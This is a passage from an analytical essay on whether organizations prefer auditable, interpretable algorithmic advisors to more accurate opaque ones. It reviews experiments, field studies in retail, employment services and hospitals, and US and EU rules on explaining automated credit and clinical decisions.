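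However, the repayment bonus accounts for only about nine points of the avoidance. Nearly half of the people with a fixed bonus also skipped the explanation, and some of them may have wanted to finish sooner. The explanation was optional and did not change the prediction, so nobody had to give up accuracy to get it. The experiment is better evidence about what employees do with an explainable system than about which system their employer would buy.

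### Undervaluing a useful explanation

In another experiment, Chan removed the conflict between fairness and profit. Participants predicted whether a past borrower had repaid a loan, and could buy an explanation of the AI's rating. Each participant named the highest price they would pay, and a random draw then set the actual price. They bought the explanation only if the price was no higher than their bid. Participants did best by bidding what the explanation was worth to them, because a lower bid risked missing an explanation worth buying and a higher one risked overpaying.

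The AI had rated the borrower high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. The explanation would show whether the gap was the reason. After making a first bid, participants learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate, so the gap was no sign of trouble.

This news made the explanation more valuable. Before it, participants had little reason to doubt the rating, whatever the explanation revealed. Afterwards, they should have disregarded the rating only if the gap had caused it, which the explanation could show. But their bids for the explanation fell by 25.6 percent. Bids rose, by 23.7 percent, only when Chan guided people through this reasoning.

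Participants seem to have treated their own knowledge as a replacement for the explanation, when they needed both. A loan officer who knows that an applicant's late payments were a clerical error, for example, still needs the explanation. A low price for explanations therefore doesn't prove that they are of little use to the buyer. Professionals who see many such cases might learn to value explanations correctly, but Chan's participants didn't have that experience.

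### A number that somebody else will check

Chan's loan officers avoided explanations that could embarrass them. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) examined a different concern, whether somebody else would accept a person's figures. The researchers asked 410 online workers to imagine that they owned a house and to estimate its value. Half needed the estimate to decide whether to sell. The others would report it on an application for a small business loan, where a loan officer might question it.

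Participants made an estimate, received advice and then gave a final figure. The researchers measured reliance with a standard formula:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − advice).

Suppose a participant first values the house at $300,000. The advice in this experiment was always 6 percent lower than the participant's own estimate, so it would be $282,000. If the final estimate is $291,000, the participant has moved $9,000 of the $18,000 towards the advice, and the weight is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and fully adopting it gives 1. A higher weight means that people rely more on the advice, whether or not that reliance is justified.

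The advice came either from an estate agent or from a website that used proprietary statistical models. Some participants also read that 90 percent of the advisor's valuations fell within $5,000 of the sale price. The average weights included these:

| Advisor and purpose | No accuracy figure | 90 percent accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Estate agent, loan application | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Algorithm, loan application | 0.72 | 0.70 |
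| Algorithm, decision to sell | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The accuracy figure increased people's reliance on both advisors when they were deciding whether to sell, but only on the estate agent when they had to report the value on a loan application. Aghazadeh and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people who expect scrutiny pay more attention to the 10 percent of valuations that miss and forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's. Alternatively, people filling in the loan application may already have relied on the algorithm so heavily that the figure could add little, though the estate agent's weight did reach 0.79. When the researchers analysed the algorithm alone, they found only weak evidence that the figure affected reliance on it differently in the two settings.

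Without an accuracy figure, people relied on the algorithm much more for the loan application than for the decision to sell. A follow-up experiment suggests why. Its 101 participants all had to report a value on a loan application and could choose either advisor. Of those told to be accurate, 63 percent preferred the estate agent, while 54 percent of those told to be objective preferred the algorithm. Participants generally thought people were more prone to bias and algorithms more prone to error.

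This complicates the theory that accountability makes people want reasons they can check. Neither advisor showed its calculations, and the website's models were proprietary. People who expected scrutiny could still defend their figure by saying it came from an impartial source. A bank manager might justify using an opaque model the same way if the people asking questions care more about favouritism than about the reasoning in a particular case.

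The pressure to justify the advice was mild, though. On a seven-point scale, people filling in the loan application rated their concern about justifying the advice at 3.82, compared with 3.44 for people deciding whether to sell. No real loan officer read the application. A homeowner also has a reason to resist a low valuation, so people might respond differently to advice that suits them.

### Paying for one more sentence

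Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, asked what people would pay for advice that came with an explanation. In their online game, 449 Americans ran a lemonade stand for 14 days. Each morning they saw a weather forecast and the price of lemons, then decided how many cups to make. From the third day, an advisor recommended a number. Participants kept their profits, which were counted in coins worth two cents each.

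Everyone got advice from the same process, but the wording differed. Some people read only that an algorithm recommended, say, six cups. Others also read that the recommendation drew on several years of data from lemonade stands. A third version added the kinds of information used, such as the player's past sales, and a fourth added the claim that the algorithm was 90 percent certain.

Near the end of the game, the researchers asked participants how much they would pay to keep the advice. People who had seen no explanation offered an average of 1.005 coins (about 2 cents), and people who had seen any of the three one-sentence explanations offered 1.774 (about 3.5 cents). The offers did not differ significantly among the three explanations, though some were more detailed than others.

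None of those sentences would have let a player check the recommendation of six cups, because they named the data but not the calculation. The result supports the suspicion that a supplier can charge more for apparent auditability, though the sums are too small to predict what a bank would pay. Some players may also have reasonably taken the sentence as a sign that the advisor had good data.

The same players were willing to follow advice without seeing it. On day 11, the game introduced an autopilot that set the number of cups without showing the recommendation. That day, 94 percent of participants used the advice, either by autopilot or by accepting it themselves, up from 66 percent the day before. People can evidently want an explanation without wanting to supervise the advisor, at least when a bad decision costs a few cents.

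FM magazine's *Mitigating algorithm aversion for internal investment decisions* describes another experiment in which a persuasive message did better than a technical one. Participants played managers choosing among three machines or three job candidates, and could request an algorithm's advice at a small cost. Without an explanation, about 50 percent requested it for machines and about 20 percent for candidates. Giving participants five general reasons why the company's management thought the algorithm useful raised requests for advice on candidates to nearly the level for machines. A more technical explanation also increased these requests, but by less.

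### When people see that the method is simple

A true and complete explanation can make people use good advice less. *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) first asked 450 students in a management class whether they would want to know how an algorithm reached its advice, and about 95 percent said yes. The students then chose which spare parts to stock without exceeding a weight limit. An algorithm ranked the parts by value per unit of weight and picked from the top, which gave the best possible answer in every case. Students who received an explanation of this method followed the advice less often than those who did not.

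The researchers then ran a larger experiment with 509 online workers, who forecast demand for ten products from the previous ten periods. After making their own forecasts, they all saw the same forecasts from an algorithm. One group learned nothing about how it worked. Another learned that it averaged the ten periods. A third received an explanation of a neural network, with the calculations needed to reproduce its forecasts. Participants earned more for accurate final forecasts.

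| Explanation | Weight of advice | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | Average error (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 3.65 | 111 |
| Average of past demand | 36.5% | 6.36 | 135 |
| Neural network | 55.6% | 4.64 | 107 |

People made the least use of the method they understood best. The group given that method also made worse final forecasts, with an average error 21.4 percent higher than that of the group given no explanation. All three groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the algorithm, whose average error was 66 units.

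Participants gave a method's advice less weight if they considered the method too simple for the task, but not if they considered it too complex. Haubitz and colleagues conclude that managers should be careful about revealing simple methods. This is a problem for suppliers of interpretable models, because a points score may look like something the buyer could have invented.

The advice was always good, so the experiment could show only the harm from such scepticism. Demand had no trend, which made the average of past periods the best forecast. A fair test of transparency would include some bad formulas. If sales had been growing steadily, for example, people who saw the formula could have noticed that it would forecast too low, while people who saw only the number might have trusted it.

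### After a visible mistake

Many researchers explain resistance to algorithms with "algorithm aversion", a term from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the paper's first study, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school and used facts such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real students had done. They chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or a statistical model's, and earned a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

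Before choosing, some participants watched the model make 15 predictions and saw how each turned out. They were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform. This held across five studies, even among people who had seen the model beat the human forecaster. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

An opaque model's good record may therefore be less persuasive than it seems, because people who work with the model see each mistake, not just a reassuring figure such as 95 percent accuracy. But the studies do not show that people prefer auditable advisors, because participants did not see the model's formula and the alternative was human judgment, which is usually harder to audit.

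*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared software with people at predicting which jokes somebody would find funny. The software did better than strangers, friends and family, but people were still reluctant to rely on it, partly because they believed that human recommendations were easier to understand. A friend who picks the right joke may not know why it seemed right, so people can feel that they understand a recommendation even when there is no reasoning they could inspect.

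Explanations may soften people's reaction to an advisor's mistake. On the seventh day of the lemonade game, the advisor recommended ten cups and nobody bought any. The next day, use of the algorithm fell by 41 percent among people who had seen no explanation, but by only 16 percent among those who knew what kinds of information it used and 21 percent among those who had read that it was 90 percent certain. Staying with the advisor was sensible, because its other recommendations in that part of the game were perfect. But the explanations did not cover what had gone wrong, so they might have kept people using a bad advisor too.

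Later work has made algorithm aversion look less general. As with hiring formulas, people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can modify it, and Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that being able to change it even slightly is enough. In the lemonade game, people initially accepted advice about equally often from an unexplained algorithm (58 percent) and a human expert (56 percent). They then adopted the algorithm faster while it was performing well, but after the failure they again accepted advice from both about equally often. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), which pools many experiments, finds that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they prefer humans, by about half a standard deviation on average. The preference for AI was stronger in people's attitudes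 than in their behaviour, which is another reason not to treat survey answers as evidence of what people would buy.

### No single price for an explanation

A conjoint survey estimates one average value for having an explanation, but these experiments suggest that the value can be positive or negative. For people with a bonus at stake, an explanation that might expose discrimination can have negative value, because it could force them to choose between money and conscience. A sentence about lemonade data can increase what people pay for the same advice, but fully explaining a simple formula can make good advice less attractive.

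People's choices also depend on who will see them. Participants in the house valuation leaned towards an algorithm when they had to look impartial, and Chan's participants punished people who had chosen not to know. To predict demand for auditable models, a supplier would therefore need to know what the explanations are likely to reveal and whether the buyer's superiors, customers or regulators will see them.

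The stakes were small and the tasks were short. Participants spent an average of about 7 minutes on the house valuation, 10 on the demand forecasts and 13 on the lemonade game. Those who forecast demand earned an average of $1.36. Online workers lose money by reading slowly, so they may skip explanations that a salaried loan officer would read. They also have no colleagues to persuade or career to protect, and they rarely use an advisor long enough to learn when it fails.

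Professionals might not behave better. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which people with expertise in the subject relied less on a formula than others did, and performed worse as a result. Experts may also be better at spotting a bad formula, but an experiment can't test this if its formula is always more accurate than they are.

None of these experiments made participants choose between an auditable advisor and a more accurate opaque one. The lemonade and demand studies varied the explanation but not the quality of the advice, and Chan's loan officers could have the prediction with or without an explanation. An experimenter could measure how much accuracy people would give up for auditability by offering both advisors for the same fee, paying participants for correct decisions, and making the auditable advisor gradually less accurate until they switched to the opaque one.

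## Studies inside companies and hospitals

Researchers have studied shop planners, job counsellors, price setters and radiologists who used algorithms in their ordinary work. These employees have colleagues, habits and customers that participants in a ten-minute experiment lack. Some of the studies also used sales or unemployment records to judge the results.

### Two models for stocking shops

Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade, employs allocators who decide how many of each product to send to each store. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared how the allocators used two models.

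For half of the decisions, the allocators received recommendations from a weighted average of sales in the previous three weeks. For the other half, they came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with information about promotions and holidays. Anyone can work out the average by hand. If a store sold 10, 12 and then 20 bags, and the weights are 20, 30 and 50 percent, the average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.5 × 20 = 15.6, so the recommendation is 16 bags. The allocators had no such calculation to follow for the machine-learning model.

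Both models' recommendations sometimes conflicted with the allocators' initial judgments. When demand seemed very uncertain, the allocators accepted recommendations from the machine-learning model more often than those from the average, and got better results with it. In *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article about the study for MIT's business school, Brown writes that overruling the average led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue. Because the two models performed about equally well, DeStefano and colleagues attribute the worse results to the overruling rather than to the average itself.

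They then held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions, to find out why. One explanation they propose is "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject a readable model's recommendation because they think they understand a complicated process better than they do. When the average produced a surprising number, allocators made up a story about how past sales had led to it, then adjusted the number to fit. In the example, an allocator might decide that last week's 20 bags went to a single coach party and send only 12. If demand had really risen, the store would run out. Allocators couldn't explain the machine-learning model's numbers this way, so they rejected its recommendations less often.

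The other explanation is that allocators trusted the machine-learning model because they knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it.

### Was it the readability?

The result is hard to interpret because the opaque model was also the one the peers had worked on. DeStefano and colleagues credit the combination of peer involvement and a model that allocators couldn't question. A company that only hid its formula might get no such benefit. In *The Effect of Social Information on Reliance and Efficacy in AI-assisted Prediction*, Alsobay (2024) found that social information can change how much people trust an algorithm but detected no effect on how well they use its advice. Colleagues' approval could therefore have raised acceptance at Tapestry even if the model had been poor.

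The allocators may also have thought the average too crude, as some people did in the demand-forecasting experiment by Haubitz and colleagues. At Tapestry they would sometimes have been right, because a three-week average doesn't account for a holiday next week. Two models can also be equally accurate overall but fail in different weeks. An allocator who raises the average's figure before a holiday is using its readability as an auditor would hope, by seeing what it leaves out and correcting for it. The lost sales suggest that the corrections did more harm than good overall, but some were probably sensible.

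Tapestry could have separated these explanations by having allocators help build both models and by giving the readable one the same 16 weeks of data and the same holiday calendar. A small linear formula could use all of that and still be easy to read. The experiment is good evidence that staff can make worse decisions by overruling a readable model, but weaker evidence that readability alone makes them overrule it. It does not measure how much accuracy anyone would give up for readability, because the two models were about equally good and the allocators didn't choose between them.

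### Explanations that contradict a counsellor's beliefs

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that avoided one of these problems by keeping the model the same and varying only the explanation. It took place in a public employment service in a European Union country, where counsellors must judge whether each newly unemployed person is likely to stay out of work for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, an opaque model built from many decision trees gave the counsellors a probability of this for each person and rated the risk as low, medium or high. The counsellors could keep the rating or replace it with their own.

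The researchers randomly chose three job centres, where 79 counsellors would see SHAP explanations alongside the rating and the probability. The 77 counsellors at three other centres saw only the rating and the probability. For a person rated high risk, the explanation listed the six facts that raised the estimate most. In December 2021 the researchers collected records of who had become long-term unemployed.

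Counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation included a fact that the model treated differently than they would have. For example, the model tended to rate college graduates as a higher risk, other things being equal. A counsellor who believes that a degree helps people find work might dwell on that and pay less attention to the person's age or how long they had been unemployed. Wan and colleagues think that explanations do harm by drawing attention to such disagreements and away from the rest of the file. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) also reports a field experiment in which explanations led to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever fits one's existing beliefs.

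This result supports the idea of overconfident troubleshooting. Trust in colleagues can't explain the result, because both groups of counsellors used the same model. But the researchers assigned only three whole job centres to each group, so differences in local management or job markets could have affected the comparison. The finding also concerns explanations that clash with a belief, so it does not imply that counsellors would be better off without explanations in other cases.

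Explanations can help when staff are able to check them on the spot. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) found that factory workers and radiologists inspected images more accurately when the AI highlighted the areas behind its judgment. An inspector can check the highlighted area for a scratch. When an AI cites a college degree as a reason somebody will stay out of work, a counsellor has no similar way to check and has to choose between the model and a prior belief.

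### Clearance prices at Zara

Staff may resist a model because its goal differs from theirs, not because they dislike its reasoning. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines seven clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara, where software recommends price cuts and each country's manager decides whether to follow them. In a 2008 pilot, the software increased clearance revenue by almost 6 percent. After Zara introduced it widely in 2010, managers often ignored its recommendations, sometimes more than half the time according to IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023). Revenue was lower for managers who deviated from the recommendations more often.

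Before the software, managers set prices largely by how soon the stock would run out. The software was designed to maximize revenue, which can mean selling more slowly. Suppose a shop has 100 shirts left. At €10 it would sell all of them and take €1,000, while at €15 it would sell 80 and take €1,200. The software would recommend €15, but a manager focused on stock would notice the 20 unsold shirts.

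The records fit this account. In countries where Zara owned the stores, the probability that a manager would deviate from the recommendation rose 2.3 percent with each additional week needed to clear the stock and 6.8 percent with each additional price to set. Franchise managers, by contrast, showed a weak tendency to follow the software more when they had more prices to set, perhaps to reduce their work.

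Zara changed the software's display twice. The first change added the revenue measure that the software was designed to maximize, which had no significant effect on whether managers followed the recommendations. The second added a reference point so that managers could tell whether their own revenue figure was good or bad. With both changes, franchise managers' adherence rose 9.5 percentage points from 46.4 percent.

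Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe the second change as making the feedback more interpretable, but neither change let managers see how the software arrived at a price. Managers learned how well their decisions were working, which gave them a reason to trust the software without being able to audit it. *Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans' Inventory Ordering Behaviors?* similarly reports two field experiments in which managers placed better stock orders once they had information about the algorithm's performance, including its failures. In laboratory work for *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, feedback on outcomes also raised trust more reliably than interpretability did. Shops can collect this kind of feedback quickly because they soon learn whether a price or an order was right.

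Like Zara's managers, staff at other companies often overrule their software. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a consumer electronics company whose experts were still overriding their inventory software more than 80 percent of the time after a year. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments on a firm's pricing algorithm and found that managers' overrides could reduce profits, although some overrides were much better than others. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines supermarket staff who order less fresh food than an automated system proposes and so risk running out. Because overruling is so common, a company can't assume that staff overrule a particular model because they can see how it works, or that they would stop if they couldn't.

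### Radiologists and an unexplained second opinion

In a hospital, hiding the reasoning had nearly the opposite effect from the one at Tapestry. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina studied three departments of a major US hospital where radiologists used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. The tools often disagreed with a radiologist's first reading and gave no reasons, which left the radiologists less certain than before and with no obvious way to settle the disagreement.

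In two of the departments, the radiologists did not incorporate the tools' results into their final judgments. In the third they did so consistently, because they put effort into relating each result to their own knowledge of the case. Those tools were opaque too, so the radiologists themselves had to reconcile the results with their opinions.

When the clinicians told interviewers that they could do without an explanation if accuracy was guaranteed, they were imagining a tool in general. A radiologist is in a harder position when the software finds something on a scan where they saw nothing. The tool's general accuracy is little help in deciding who is right about this patient, and the radiologist is responsible for the report.

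These circumstances may explain why the radiologists and the allocators reacted differently. The allocators were unsure about demand and had little other information, and they knew that colleagues had vetted the opaque model. Radiologists read the same image the software analysed, so they have a competing opinion to defend. Because the hospital study was fieldwork and not an experiment, it can't establish whether patients would have been better off if the two departments had followed the tools.

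### Who asks for explanations inside a firm

None of these employees had picked the software they worked with. Two interview studies from 2020 give some idea of who in an organization wants interpretable models, and why.

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organizations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation methods. They mostly hoped explanations would help them find out why a model performed badly on certain cases. Those in finance also needed internal risk and legal teams to approve their models, and one company wanted to show customers how it decided whether to accept them.

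The other 30 or so people worked at organizations that had tried explanation methods or advised firms that had. The readers of the explanations were mostly the engineers who had built the models, and they used the explanations to look for faults before deployment. Of the eight uses that Bhatt and colleagues list in detail, five served engineers and the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators.

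Organizations had several reasons to keep explanations from outsiders. Some methods were too slow to produce an explanation while a customer waited, and some could leak private information. Explanations often differed from what experts in the field believed, partly because the models had picked up coincidental patterns in the data. Some organizations therefore had an expert approve each explanation before users saw it.

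Bhatt and colleagues report that, for many organizations, keeping explanations close to experts' intuitions was key to success. That practice could defeat the purpose of an audit. If a lending model relies on a meaningless pattern, a faithful explanation will look wrong to an expert, which is a useful warning about the model. The organization could heed the warning and repair the model, or it could look for an explanation that the expert likes better. The second response would leave it with a persuasive account of a faulty model.

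The organizations did run some technical checks. They tested the loan officers' explanations for completeness, meaning that the contributions assigned to the separate facts add up to the model's output. An explanation can pass this test and still assign the wrong contributions to individual facts.

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*. They distinguish people who build models, people who try to break them and people who use their results. Interpretability helped these groups trust one another as well as the model. For instance, a data scientist who can explain why a credit model penalizes a certain kind of business may find it easier to win over colleagues who know that business. Comparing models only by error rate leaves out this benefit to the organization. Hong and colleagues recruited interviewees through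 acquaintances and invited people who had dealt with interpretability problems, so their sample probably overstates how much the average company cares about the subject.

Both studies took place before language models became common in offices, and many more employees may since have begun to see explanations. Later research has focused on what happens when employees use a system. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, for example, separates studies in which customers use an algorithm themselves from studies in which an employee uses it to serve them. Neither kind of study shows why the company chose the algorithm.

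### What the buyer wants and what the staff will use

The buyers and users of a system can want opposite things. A hospital's management may choose an opaque tool for its accuracy, but radiologists may then leave its results out of their reports. A retailer's management may choose a readable formula so that it can check the recommendations, but its allocators may keep making what they see as corrections. In both cases, a buyer who looked only at test results would overestimate what the system will achieve.

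A simple calculation gives a better estimate. Let *m* be the share of cases in which the model is right, *s* the share in which staff are right on their own, and *a* the share of recommendations that staff accept. If they overrule the model at random, the organization will be right in a share of cases equal to

*a* × *m* + (1 − *a*) × *s*.

Suppose loan officers are right 70 percent of the time on their own. If they accept the advice of a 90 percent accurate model in only 60 percent of cases, their decisions will be right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 82 percent of the time. If they accept the advice of an 86 percent accurate model in 90 percent of cases, they will be right about 84 percent of the time, so the bank should buy the less accurate model. If officers are good at spotting the model's mistakes, overruling it reduces accuracy by less than this and may even improve it. The bank would have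 to test with its own staff whether the readable or the opaque model is accepted more often, since the results from Tapestry's allocators and the hospital's radiologists suggest opposite answers.

Most studies don't observe the purchase itself, so they can't establish whether buyers prefer auditable advisors to more accurate opaque ones. Records of what a company ended up using don't show why the company chose it. PYMNTS's *Tapestry Rewrites the Retail Playbook by Thinking Like a Tech Company* reports that Tapestry uses machine learning to detect the underlying demand for products it sells year after year, and combines the forecasts with expert judgment. The company could have chosen machine learning because it was more accurate, because the staff who allocate stock accepted it, or for some other reason.

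The interviews by Bhatt and colleagues provide a little more evidence about buyers, because about a third of their second group were executives. Executives tended to consider explanations necessary to meet their organization's own AI principles. One research scientist said that superiors had strongly promoted explainability, and in some organizations it had become a box to tick. An executive with that motive would have reason to buy a system that produces explanations, even if only the engineers ever read them.

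## What the law asks for and what organizations have deployed

Executives who buy explainable systems to follow their organization's own principles usually have to satisfy regulators too. A legal rule can lead an organization to use an auditable advisor even if nobody there prefers it. The rules also differ in how much they require. A lender can nearly always give some reason for refusing a loan, but it is harder to prove that the reason correctly describes what the model did.

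### Letters to refused borrowers

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that turns down a credit application must give the applicant an adverse-action notice that states the main reasons or explains how to request them. In its official commentary on the regulation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so a lender that refused somebody over late payments can't cite a short credit history instead.

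The letter can still be brief. A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved too recently. The CFPB also thinks that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help applicants. An applicant may therefore learn little about what would change the decision from a letter that meets every requirement.

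With a points score, the lender can find the reasons by arithmetic, but it first has to choose a comparison. The commentary allows lenders to compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. With invented figures, the two comparisons might look like this:

| Factor | This applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
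| Late payments | 18 | 30 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 25 | 32 |

The applicant fell short of people near the pass mark by 12 points on late payments and 5 on credit history. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls were 4 and 12. The lender's letter could accurately list either factor first.

A neural network has no such points to compare, so its owner needs a post-hoc method such as SHAP to pick the reasons. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which comes close to requiring proof that a stated reason is true. It noted that this validation may not be possible for less interpretable models.

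The bureau withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) also lists a withdrawn 2023 circular that told lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one. Regulation B and its commentary stayed in force, so the reasons lenders give must still be accurate. An article by the National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains how lawyers can keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court.

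Lenders therefore must still state true reasons, but they don't have to send evidence with the letter. Applicants see the list of reasons but not the model, so an applicant who suspects the reasons are false needs an examiner or a lawsuit to find out.

### What bank examiners ask about a model

Bank examiners review models before and after banks use them on customers. From 2011, American banks worked from SR 11-7, guidance to validate their models, monitor them and have independent experts challenge them. The Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

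The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is much weaker than a rule because the issuing agencies promise not to criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or behave unsafely.

A simple model has some advantages under this guidance. The agencies regard complexity as a source of risk, and they expect banks to test complex and important models more rigorously. Their definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic, as well as fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The guidance probably wouldn't cover a loan officer's handwritten rule of thumb, but it would cover a rule list that a computer learned from past borrowers, because that list rests on statistics.

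A bank can put a dollar value on these advantages and compare it with the savings from a more accurate model. Suppose that validating a neural network costs a bank $200,000 more than validating a points score, and that the network would save $150,000 a year in bad loans. The savings would cover the extra cost in 16 months, so the bank should buy the network if it expects to use it for longer than that. A bank with few borrowers might save only $20,000 a year and need 10 years to recover the cost.

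The guidance doesn't require a model that people can read. Banks are supposed to check that a model is conceptually sound, which for some models means examining the theory behind it. For others, the agencies suggest that it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or compare the model with other models. A bank could therefore defend an opaque model by showing that its predictions agree with those of well-tested alternatives and with what later happened. These tests check the model's predictions but don't establish that the reasons in a letter to a borrower are true.

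The guidance also says banks should have their models challenged by experts who know the subject, are independent of the developers and have enough standing to force changes. This could expose a false explanation, because an expert with full access to a model can test the explanation in ways that a refused borrower can't. But the agencies accept that a bank may never receive the code, data or method behind a product it buys. They still ask the bank to understand the product's design and performance, and to keep comparing its output with actual results.

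The guidance excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves. These are the most opaque systems a bank can buy, but the agencies consider them too new and changeable to cover, and leave banks to choose suitable controls. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* reports that the agencies plan to ask the public for information about both kinds of AI.

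### Clinical software that a doctor can check

American medical law gives software makers a more direct incentive to show how their software reaches its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from regulation as a medical device, which can spare its maker a costly review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must support a health professional's decisions and not analyse medical images or signals from the body. Its maker must also intend it to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software to diagnose or treat a patient. Hooper Lundy quotes the full wording.

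A program might recommend a lower dose of an antibiotic because a patient's kidneys are working poorly. A doctor who can see the kidney test result and the dosing guideline can check the recommendation in a minute. If the program gives only the dose, the doctor has to trust it or work out the dose from the patient's notes.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets the exemption. The agency issued it on January 6 and replaced it with a new version on January 29. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the agency recommends that makers state what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it needs, and that they describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm.

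A maker could write all of that about a neural network. But a description of how the model was trained and tested does not explain why it recommended a lower dose for a particular patient, so a doctor might still be unable to review the basis for that recommendation. The legal test is what the maker intended the software to allow, and the law does not mention any experiment to find out whether the displayed reasons are faithful or whether doctors read them.

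Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that software for time-critical decisions may fail the FDA's test of independent review, because the doctor may not have time to do one. An alarm warning that a patient is about to collapse could lose the exemption no matter how clearly it displays its reasons. Covington adds that the FDA has not defined "time-critical", so makers can't be sure which products this affects.

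The FDA has become more lenient in another respect. It previously expected exempt software to offer doctors a choice of options, but Hooper Lundy's lawyers report that it will no longer enforce its requirements against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA's commissioner presented the changes as a way to promote innovation in AI, although the guidance does not specifically mention AI.

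Opaque software remains legal. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes how the FDA exempts some software and regulates the rest as devices. If doctors can't check a product, its maker can instead submit evidence of safety and performance to the agency. In effect, the Cures Act lets inspection by the doctor replace inspection by the regulator. The exemption therefore spares makers of auditable software the expense of a device review, which is probably a large saving for small companies that can't easily pay for one.

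### A refused phone contract and the EU's AI Act

European law gives more weight to the person affected by a decision. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. She asked the agency how it had reached that result, and the dispute went to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22.

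EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. It might be enough to tell the person how different their data would have had to be to change the result.

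A published neural network would therefore fail the court's test, and so might a published points score with no explanation. The agency would have to tell her something like "with two fewer late payments, you would have passed". She could use that to correct a mistake in her file or argue that the agency was treating her unfairly. A company can produce such a statement for an opaque model by changing the inputs and rerunning the model, so the ruling pushes companies towards interpretable models less than it might seem to.

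The court also ruled that a company that considers its method a trade secret must show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This lets the authority or court compare the company's explanation with its method. The ruling does not require companies to prove in advance that every explanation is accurate.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that lenders and employers use. Article 13 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy and known limitations. Article 86 lets people affected by certain decisions demand that the deployer explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

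Neither article bans opaque models or prescribes a test of whether an explanation is faithful. A bank could perhaps satisfy Article 86 by stating that a network rated the applicant as high risk, that a loan officer confirmed the rating, and that late payments were the main factor. Courts will have to decide how much more detail a "clear and meaningful" explanation requires.

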